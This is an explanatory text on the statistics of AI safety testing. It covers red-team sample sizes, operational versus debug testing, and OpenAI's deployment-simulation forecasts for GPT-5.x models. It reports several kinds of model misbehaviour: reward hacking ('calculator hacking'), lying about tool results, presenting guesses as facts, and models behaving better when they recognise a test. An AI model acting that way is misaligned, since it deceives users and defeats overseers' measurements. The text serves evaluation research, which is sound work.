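In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make a system produce something harmful. Companies often report that the system produced nothing harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, calculates how high the harm rate could still be after such a result. If a system produces nothing harmful on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174, for prompts like those in the test. The next table gives the chance that a system with a given true harm rate produces nothing harmful in tests of different sizes.

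| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

The largest of the paper's eight test sets has 2,100 prompts, so tests like these are large enough to rule out common harms but far too small to rule out rare ones. The paper argues that, for the rarest harms, companies should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

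The paper also calculates how strongly a clean result favors one harm rate over another twice as high. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is hardly any evidence. How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers a wrongful release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a clean run that is 100 times as likely under the lower rate. This takes 915 prompts for the first pair of rates and 9,204 for the second.

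These calculations apply only to the test prompts. A clean result sets no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless some assumption connects the test prompts to real use.

That connection is doubtful for ordinary chats, because the test prompts were more similar to each other (0.18) than to real queries (0.057) in the paper's comparison with user traffic, described earlier. These figures can't show whether it holds for deliberate attacks, which include translated, encoded and role-play prompts, because no large public collection of real attacks exists. By another measure, however, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from the ordinary queries, so they are probably not both representative samples of the same attack traffic.

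Human attackers adapt, so their prompts can't be counted as separate trials. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one in light of the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires another person who hasn't seen the first expert's notes. A single campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If it would find harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign that finds nothing is nine times as likely with an acceptable system. Fixed prompts would provide the same evidence after about 4,400 harmless responses in a row, if unsafe systems respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. If the attackers would also find harm in 85% of acceptable systems, a campaign that finds nothing is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable system. These percentages are invented for illustration, and according to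 the paper, companies almost never report the real ones.

To measure how often red teams detect a fault, testers need a positive control, which is a system known to have that fault. The shop could remove the safety instructions from a copy of its assistant and count how many of its red teams notice. To estimate how often they report a fault that isn't there, it would have to give the same teams a version it considers acceptable, without telling them which is which. Even then, the real assistant could look safer than it is if its model behaves better when it recognises a test.

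## Dividing a testing budget between the two

Suppose the shop can run and grade 2,000 conversations before its next release. It could draw all of them at random, write all of them as stress cases, or do some of each. The best split depends on what the tests are for. Zhao distinguishes acceptance testing, which estimates how well a system will do in use, from debug testing, which looks for faults to repair. He compares acceptance testing to a driving examination, which follows a set protocol that resembles ordinary driving, and debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor makes the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres.

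To estimate the failure rate, the shop needs cases with known inclusion probabilities. Random sampling also finds faults, usually the common ones first, so the better way to find faults is less clear. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, notes that representative tests may even find more bugs than tests aimed at bugs.

### Comparing methods by what is left after repair

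*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares operational testing with debug testing by the failure rate that remains after developers have repaired everything the tests revealed. Most earlier comparisons used only each method's chance of producing at least one failure. In operational testing, testers draw cases from the operational profile, so the cases are representative. In debug testing, they choose cases that they expect to fail or that exercise every part of the program. Stress testing is one kind of debug testing.

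Frankl and colleagues avoid the word "fault" because programmers can repair the same failure in many ways and may disagree about what was wrong. They use "failure region" for the set of inputs that a given repair turns from failures into successes. If the assistant mixes up orders whenever a customer's message mentions two of them, and one change to its instructions fixes this, those messages form one failure region.

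Each region has a failure rate *q*, the chance that a random use falls in it, and a detection rate *d*, the chance that one debug test falls in it. A region goes undetected through *T* independent debug tests with probability (1 − *d*)ᵀ, and then continues to add *q* to the system's failure rate. For *m* regions, the expected failure rate after debug testing and repair is

*q*₁(1 − *d*₁)ᵀ + *q*₂(1 − *d*₂)ᵀ + … + *q*ₘ(1 − *d*ₘ)ᵀ

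A representative test hits each region as often as users do, so the formula for representative testing has *q* in place of *d*:

*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)ᵀ + *q*₂(1 − *q*₂)ᵀ + … + *q*ₘ(1 − *q*ₘ)ᵀ

The formulas rest on several assumptions:

- Testers notice every failure.
- Each repair removes the whole region and causes no new failures.
- Everyone who sees a given failure makes the same repair.
- Regions do not overlap.
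- The program always responds to the same input in the same way.

These assumptions fit AI systems poorly. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, and retraining it changes its behaviour on many inputs. At T-Tech, for example, extra training on tools lowered the model's score on general requests by more than three points. Repairs can also be too narrow. Frankl and colleagues warn that a debugger may fix only the part of a region that the failed test came from. If the shop's developers add a rule that reacts to the word "smoke", the assistant will pass the stress case but may still fail a customer who writes that the battery is "steaming". The formulas are therefore useful for comparing ways of searching, but not for predicting how reliable an AI system will become.

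### When each method wins

If there is only one failure region, debug testing is better when *d* is greater than *q*. If the two kinds of test differ in cost and both rates are small, debug testing is better when *d* times the number of debug tests the budget allows exceeds *q* times the number of representative tests it allows. If a stress case written by a fire officer costs as much as grading ten logged conversations, it must be more than ten times as likely as a logged conversation to hit the region to be the better choice.

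With several failure regions, debug testing is better if it is more likely than ordinary use to hit each one. Frankl and colleagues suspect that most testers who trust debug testing believe this condition holds, and call it a very strong assumption. Representative testing is at least as good if all regions have the same failure rate and both kinds of test are equally likely to hit some region, because it spreads its hits evenly across the regions. Only debug testing offers any hope of finding extremely rare failures, but it can't demonstrate that the resulting system is reliable enough.

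Frankl and colleagues also work out how testers should divide their effort if the total chance of hitting a region on each test is fixed. The best division makes *q*(1 − *d*)ᵀ⁻¹ equal for all regions that get any effort. This is the same condition as in Novikov's formula for the best training mixture, with tests in place of training examples. If testers can run only one test, they should aim it at the region with the highest failure rate. As the number of tests grows, they should spread their effort more evenly.

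Testing that finds more failures can leave a worse product than testing that finds fewer. In a scenario Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", a system has many failure regions that debug tests hit easily but users almost never reach, and one large region that debug tests usually miss. Testers find and repair one failure after another, but the system hardly improves.

They also construct a case in which debug testing is less likely to find a failure but leaves a more reliable program. The program has one region with a failure rate of 0.1%, which debug tests detect well, and 19 regions with failure rates of 0.01%, which they almost never detect. After 400 tests, representative testing is more likely to have found at least one failure (69% against 64%), but debug testing leaves a slightly lower failure rate (0.226% against 0.250%). From about 1,318 tests onwards, representative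 testing leaves the lower failure rate, because by then it has usually found the large region too and it continues to find small ones. The better method therefore depends partly on how many tests the team can run.

Even testers with good intuition can miss a target. In another of the paper's examples, one failure region affects 1% of uses and five others affect 0.1% each, for a total failure rate of 1.5%. To reach the target of 1% or less, the testers must use their six tests to find either the large region or all five small ones. The debug testers run one test in each of six parts of the input space, each containing one region, and the test in the large region's part has a 1% chance of hitting it.

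| Method | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Representative tests | 9% | 6% |
| Debug tests that always find each small region | 100% | 100% |
| Debug tests that find each small region 70% of the time | 99.8% | 18% |
| Debug tests that find each small region 50% of the time | 97% | 4% |

The debug testers in the last row nearly always find something to repair, but they reach the target less often than testers who draw cases at random.

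### A worked example with two faults

This example is ours and uses the 1998 formulas. A system has two faults. Fault A affects 1% of uses and fault B affects 0.01%. Representative tests hit the faults at those rates. Each stress test has a 0.2% chance of hitting A and a 5% chance of hitting B. The team runs 100 tests of one kind and repairs any fault it finds.

With representative tests, the chance of missing A is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, and the chance of missing B is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99.0%. With stress tests, the chance of missing A is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 81.9%, and the chance of missing B is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The last column of the table gives the loss in units of one failure from A, assuming that a failure from B does 1,000 times as much harm.

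| | Faults found, on average | Failure rate after repair | Expected loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0 | 1.01% | 0.110 |
| 100 representative tests | 0.64 | 0.38% | 0.103 |
| 100 stress tests | 1.18 | 0.82% | 0.009 |

The stress testers find almost twice as many faults but leave a failure rate more than twice as high, because they usually miss A, the fault that users encounter most often. Representative testing leaves the lower failure rate up to about 2,420 tests. Beyond that, stress testers have probably found A as well, while representative testers usually still haven't found B.

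Taking harm into account reverses the ranking of the two methods at 100 tests. Representative testing barely reduces the expected loss, while stress testing brings it down to less than a tenth of what remains after representative testing. The two methods would leave the same expected loss if B were about 46 times as harmful as A. A rough estimate of the harm is therefore enough if it shows whether the ratio is well above or well below 46.

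Frankl and colleagues measure a bug's importance only by how much it adds to the failure rate, not by the consequences of its failures. They say in a footnote that their results could be applied separately to failures of each severity. In the example, counting only failures from B gives an expected failure rate of about one in 1.7 million uses after stress testing, compared with one in 10,000 after representative testing.

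### Good averages can hide bad systems

The formulas above give an average for a program with known failure regions, but real testers don't know which faults their program has. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, therefore model a population of programs that the same developers might have written, each with its own random selection of faults.

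The main example has ten possible large faults, each with a 10% chance of being present and a failure rate of 0.2%, and 20 possible small faults, each with a 90% chance of being present and a failure rate of 0.002%. A debug test has a 0.0135% chance of hitting each fault that is present, large or small, so it is worse than a representative test at finding large faults and better at finding small ones.

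| Tests | Average failure rate, representative | Average failure rate, debug | Programs with a large fault, representative | Programs with a large fault, debug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236% | 0.236% | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.031% | 0.078% | almost none | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.026% | 0.026% | almost none | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.019% | 0.003% | almost none | 1.2% |

After 16,384 tests, the two methods leave the same average failure rate, but about one in ten debug-tested programs still has a large fault. After twice as many tests, debug testing has a much lower average failure rate but still leaves a large fault in 1.2% of programs.

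Pizza and Strigini also consider a debugger who knows every place where a fault could be (52 in their example), but not which faults are present or how large they are. After 40 tests, debug testing and representative testing both leave an average failure rate of 2.3%, but 21% of debug-tested programs still have a large fault, compared with 3.5% of programs tested on representative cases.

They offer these results as conjectures, since the results come from a few invented examples and a debug tester's real detection rates could be quite different. But the results give the shop a reason to run some representative tests even if it expects stress tests to do better on average, because it releases only one assistant and its stress testers may have failed to imagine a common fault.

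### Combining the two kinds of test

A team can use both kinds of test without setting the split in advance. In the example with two faults, suppose the team runs stress tests until it finds fault B, which takes 20 tests on average, and then runs the rest of its 100 tests on representative cases. The table compares this plan with two fixed splits.

| Plan for 100 tests | Faults found, on average | Failure rate after repair | Expected loss per use |
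|---|---|---|---|
| 50 representative, 50 stress | 1.38 | 0.55% | 0.013 |
| 13 representative, 87 stress (the fixed split with the lowest loss) | 1.25 | 0.74% | 0.009 |
| Stress until B is found, then representative | 1.56 | 0.43% | 0.005 |

Switching works well because a stress test is valuable only until the team finds B. Before then, it reduces the expected loss about 46 times as much as a representative test does. Afterwards, it is only a fifth as likely as a representative test to hit A.

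In practice, testers don't know when they have found the last serious fault. They could switch to representative sampling after, say, 60 stress tests in a row without a new serious failure. If a remaining fault had a 5% chance of showing up in each test, there would be about a 5% chance of missing it in all 60. Even a longer run would miss faults that the stress tests can't trigger.

Another way to combine the methods is to aim the search for failures at inputs that users are likely to send. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) proposes this for neural networks. Its search would use the operational profile (how likely each input is in actual use), a measure of how natural an input is, and the gradient of the loss, which shows how to change an input to make the model do worse on it. The proposal leaves out deliberate attackers because their behaviour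 is hard to describe with a probability distribution.

In *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability*, Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo (2013) combine the two kinds of testing for software that must be highly reliable, where operational testing alone has limits. They report, based on probability calculations and simulations, that the combination improves reliability.

### Moving tests as results come in

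Adaptive allocation uses early results to decide where to test next. In their study of code classifiers, Asgari and colleagues included two methods that do this with strata. Gradient-based sampling gives the next test to the stratum with the largest value of

*W*² × *V* / (*n* + 1)²

where *W* is the stratum's share of the population, *V* is the estimated variance of its results so far, and *n* is the number of tests it has already had. The method aims to make the estimated failure rate more precise. With the model's confidence as the measure of risk, it found hardly more failures than simple random sampling did.

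The other method, MCUCB, also looks for failures. It calculates an upper confidence bound from each stratum's observed failure rate and gives more tests to strata with high bounds. A stratum can have a high bound because many of its cases failed or because testers have tried few of them. The table shows results for 200 tests, with strata based on DSA, a measure of how unusual an input is for the model compared with its training examples. Errors are in percentage points.

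| Task | Random: failures found | Random: error | MCUCB: failures found | MCUCB: error | DeepEST: failures found | DeepEST: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate code | 41 | 2.5 | 62 | 2.7 | 88 | 5.6 |
| Postponed maintenance | 80 | 3.4 | 126 | 4.0 | 119 | 8.3 |
| Security flaws | 77 | 3.4 | 79 | 4.1 | 75 | 8.9 |

On the first two tasks, MCUCB found over 50% more failures than random sampling with only a slightly larger error. The error stays close to that of random sampling because MCUCB still draws at random within each stratum, so testers can weight the results by the strata's population shares. It had little benefit on security flaws. DSA was the best of seven risk measures for finding failures with MCUCB on the first two tasks, so a team that has to choose a measure in advance can expect smaller gains.

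To account for harm, the shop can multiply each stratum's share under Neyman allocation by the harm a failure there would do, then rescale the shares to total 100%. This gives the most precise estimate of expected harm for a given number of tests. The table shows our calculation for 1,000 of the shop's conversations, assuming a mishandled danger report does 60 times as much harm as any other failure.

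| Kind of conversation | Tests for the most precise failure rate | Tests for the most precise expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 424 | 179 |
| Returns | 300 | 127 |
| Disputed charges | 253 | 107 |
| Danger reports | 23 | 587 |

### Reserving tests for the release decision

The shop should set aside conversations for the release decision before using the rest to find faults, because conversations that developers have used for repairs can't be used in the protected evaluation. Of its 2,000 conversations, it could reserve 1,000 as a protected representative sample and 300 as a protected stress collection, leaving 700 for development.

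The developers could start by dividing these 700 equally between representative and stress cases. For each failure, they should estimate how often it would occur in use and how much harm it would do each time, and multiply the two. They can then move tests towards whichever kind of case leads to repairs that prevent more harm for the same cost. A count of repaired failures would be a poor guide, as the debugger's nightmare shows.

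Some teams can't afford enough realistic tests. The National Academies report that cost limits how many operational tests the US military can run on defence systems before deciding on full production. This has led to proposals to combine operational test results with other test data. Zhao notes that debug cases can also contribute to a reliability estimate if developers know the selection probabilities and weight the results accordingly.

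The shop should base the release decision on the upper limit of the failure rate, not on the estimate. In an example by Zhao, a support chatbot has an estimated 1.8% rate of serious failures, but the company doesn't release it, because the 95% upper limit is 2.9% and the company requires less than 2.5%.

The table matches four common questions with the tests that suit them.

| Question | Kind of test | Result to use |
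|---|---|---|
| Is the system ready for release? | A protected representative sample, plus a protected stress collection for serious hazards | The upper limit on the failure rate, and whether the system meets the stress criterion |
| Which of two versions is better? | The same representative cases for both, plus the same stress cases if serious failures matter | The difference in failure rates, separately for each level of severity |
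| What should developers repair next? | Stress cases, known failures and representative cases from the development set | Each failure's frequency in use times its harm |
| Could the system cause a catastrophe? | Stress tests and red teaming, together with evidence about safeguards | Failures under dangerous conditions, and how often those conditions occur |

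## Checking forecasts against real use: OpenAI's GPT-5 models

OpenAI tests its models on both hard and ordinary conversations and has published the results side by side. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, a safety report from April 2026, gives two figures for harassment, meaning abusive or threatening content aimed at a person or group. On what OpenAI calls challenging prompts, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's responses were unsafe. On conversations broadly representative of ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would break its harassment policy.

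Both figures can be right because they describe different sets of conversations. The challenging prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models failed. The representative sample consists mostly of conversations where nothing would prompt a model to harass anyone.

The 17.8% failure rate on challenging prompts is 318 times the 0.056% figure for traffic, but this ratio has no clear meaning. The 0.056% depends on both how often users' messages invite harassment and how often the model goes along. If the model failed on 17.8% of all such messages, they would make up 0.3% of traffic. But OpenAI chose prompts that a model had already failed on, so the failure rate on ordinary messages that invite harassment is probably lower. If it were 2%, such messages would make up 2.8% of traffic.

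Each figure also has its own errors. GPT-5.5 did unusually badly on the challenging prompts for hate, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. OpenAI called the representative estimates experimental and sometimes significantly biased. These estimates also leave out the safeguards OpenAI uses alongside the model, so the company expected lower rates in real use.

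### How deployment simulation works

The representative estimates come from a method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
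2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, old or new. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real replies with the same instructions and compare the rates.

Fixing the instructions in the fourth step stops the developers from adjusting the definition of misbehaviour once they know the real rates. It doesn't remove the grader's errors, which can distort the forecast and the measured rate equally, so the two may match even when both are wrong.

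The OpenAI team tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as extremism, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

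They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. The other uses the challenging prompts, which exist for nine of the 20 categories. To turn a score on these prompts into a rate, the team fitted a line for each category:

log *q* = *α* × log *x* + *β*

Here *x* is a model's share of unsafe responses on the challenging prompts, and *q* is its rate in real use. Each line was fitted to only three earlier models, so the forecasts from challenging prompts were bound to be unreliable. For example, GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, and the resulting forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 11.4.

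### Forecasting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. In the nine categories with challenging prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did in 7 (54%). With the other categories included, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of changes this large.

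Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism, according to appendix tables by Williams and colleagues. None of the four models had failed any extremism prompt, so their scores were tied and predicted no change. Without these ties, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and the simulation in 9. A stress collection that every model passes can't show which model is better, even if its cases are well chosen.

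The 13 cases are also a small and partly retrospective sample. Only four are from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while the challenging prompts got two right. Some of the real changes are uncertain because they rest on very few replies. For example, GPT-5.2's extremism rate of 0.8 per 100,000 corresponds to only one or two replies in a sample of about 200,000.

### Forecasting the rates

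OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were about ten times as large. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Rate of GPT-5.2 | Estimate from challenging prompts |
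|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |

To compare the methods formally, the team gave each forecast *p* a penalty based on the observed rate *q*:

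penalty = −[*q* × log *p* + (1 − *q*) × log(1 − *p*)]

A forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the true rate. The penalty is especially large when the forecast is near zero and the event happens.

The simulation had a lower average penalty than the challenging prompts, and a lower penalty in six of the nine categories. To test whether this could be luck, the team reversed the sign of the difference in every combination of categories. The simulation's advantage was at least as large as in the real results in 24 of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so *p* = 24/512 = 0.047. Almost all of the advantage came from three categories: sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. In the last two, GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on the challenging prompts.

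The simulation's forecasts did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Their penalty was lower in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly higher on average (*p* = 0.66). This average depends heavily on the most common kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was far better at predicting lies about tools and far worse at predicting fabricated facts. With fabricated facts excluded, it would have had the lower average penalty.

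Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted rates better than the previous model's rates did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It did better in only three of the nine others. This comparison somewhat favors the simulation, because using the previous model's rates means forecasting no change, which is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every category of the first group. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will be in that group. The simulation can therefore give a developer warning of a change, which the previous model's rates can't, but it adds error in the categories that stay much the same.

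### What the team had fixed in advance

The team preregistered its forecasts, filing them publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before any team member looked at the real rates. It then found two mistakes, one in the estimates from challenging prompts and one in a rate copied from GPT-5.2. Correcting them made both rival forecasts stronger.

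| Forecasts | Simulation against challenging prompts | Simulation against unchanged rates |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March, before release | *p* = 0.13 | *p* = 0.64 |
| Filed on 20 April, before seeing the real rates | *p* = 0.006 | *p* = 0.20 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | *p* = 0.047 | *p* = 0.66 |

Only the first row contains forecasts that OpenAI could have used to decide on the release, and these did not significantly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues state that the final win over the challenging prompts "should not be described as confirmatory", because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. To their credit, they published all three rows, which matters because the middle row alone would make the method look much better established than it is.

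### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI regards this behavior, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, as reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

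Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the third step works. The team's automatic search found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, although nobody had been tracking it when OpenAI released that model. The old conversations did not need to contain the behaviour, because the new model produced it in its own replies. But this is only one success, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team ran the search in retrospect.

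### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. The team separated these causes by running another simulation in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages its own users had sent after its release. The conversations matched real use exactly, so any remaining difference from the real rate came from the test environment.

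Suppose the new model misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 replies when tested on old conversations, in 8 when tested on new ones, and in 16 in real use. Using old conversations multiplied the forecast by 1.25 (10/8), and the difference between the test environment and real use multiplied it by 0.5 (8/16). Together, they made the forecast 0.625 times the real rate. The two errors partly cancel, as they did in some of OpenAI's forecasts.

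Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for developers, who can fix their test environment but can't control what users write. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault in the environment was generating replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, and say they have since corrected this. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, which is a reason to draw the conversations from the most recent weeks.

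Before releasing a new model, a developer can measure the environment's error by simulating the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the simulated rates of misbehaviour with the known real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5. The simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour.

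If the environment distorts both models' rates equally, the distortion cancels when the developer compares one simulation with another. For harassment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 per 100,000, although the real rate was 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 up by the same factor gives 54.4, which is much closer to the real 63.4. The correction is no cure-all. For sexual content, the same calculation would have moved the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the real 110.2. (Both calculations are ours.)

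### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. To see how recognisable the simulation is, the team compared real GPT-5.2 conversations, simulated ones, and six groups of conventional evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation was real or a test. Other copies checked the model's written reasoning for signs of metagaming (reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored) and, separately, for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test.

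| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |
| States that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in others |

The conventional tests were easy to spot, often from their format alone, such as an exam question or a request for a file named "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the judge mistook for tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

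The comparison does not show that simulation has this advantage over every stress collection, because the six groups did not include OpenAI's challenging prompts, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI notes that many of its older evaluations use real traffic and so avoid the problem. A tester who wants realistic stress cases can therefore also start from real messages, where enough exist.

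### Simulating agents that use tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chats. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. If the new model made these calls on live systems, it could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools.

The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the model that simulates the tools four aids: the original session's record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close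 to the 50% expected from guessing.

This makes the simulation hard for one particular judge to recognise, but it doesn't guarantee accurate rates. If an agent takes a very different path from the original session, it will ask for files and results that the record doesn't contain, and the model simulating the tools will have to make up more of the answers.

### Repeating the forecasts with public conversations

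Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so the team also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that ends in May 2024. Over the three releases, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use these forecasts to tell a common problem from a rare one, but they would be little help in choosing between two similar models.

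*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail and adds two more models, o3 and GPT-5. It reports that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In six categories connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. Most of its conversations are very short, and 3% of the sampled conversations were a single greeting.

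Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which the graders use to detect some kinds of dishonesty. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for these categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

They then had GPT-5.4 look for misbehaviour in how 15 models from four companies replied to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that writes artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well under pressure, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect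 everyday faults. If the second is right, a developer should look at Petri's results for each serious behaviour separately instead of relying on the overall score. They also warn that an OpenAI model may judge other OpenAI models too kindly.

### What the simulation cannot see

The simulation can't reliably find rare events. In its preregistration, the team predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues derived this threshold from the size of their sample of real conversations after release. They assumed that their search would notice any behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample, and that there would be at most ten new kinds. For a total risk of 5%, the chance of missing any one kind must then be at most 0.5%:

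P(fewer than 10 examples in 700,000) ≤ 0.05/10

The lowest rate that satisfies this is 0.00286%, at which the sample would contain 20 examples on average. The search found no new kind of misbehaviour, as predicted. But a service with 10 million replies a day could produce 280 cases a day of a behaviour whose rate is just below the threshold. The guarantee also depends on the search always finding a behaviour that has ten examples in the sample, and calculator hacking is the only positive evidence that it does.

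For behaviours already on the list, OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teaming and targeted tests for rare and severe failures. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and weight the results to correct for this, as in importance sampling.

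The ChatGPT forecasts also cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and everything that comes through other companies' software. People may well discuss more sensitive matters in temporary chats than in ordinary ones, so the rates there could differ.

Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. If a new version can make phone calls, the recorded conversations won't include requests for it to make one. The team warns that its results come from a series of similar models and don't show that the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do. Because the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, the simulation also misses problems that build up as a user responds to it. Early experiments with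 several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI used the method to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol. It expected about as much disallowed content overall as from GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 10% of the time, and didn't correct for testing many categories, so some of the changes it reported may be noise. The simulation showed no calculator hacking. The 21-fold miss for GPT-5.4 weakens this evidence, although OpenAI had improved the environment since then.

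The forecast for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000 replies, compared with 56 for GPT-5.5 in April. Most of this 85% drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measures, because when it simulated both models in July under the same conditions, it found no significant difference between them in this category. OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly check April's forecasts against GPT-5.5's real rates, and said it would prioritize such checks in future reports.

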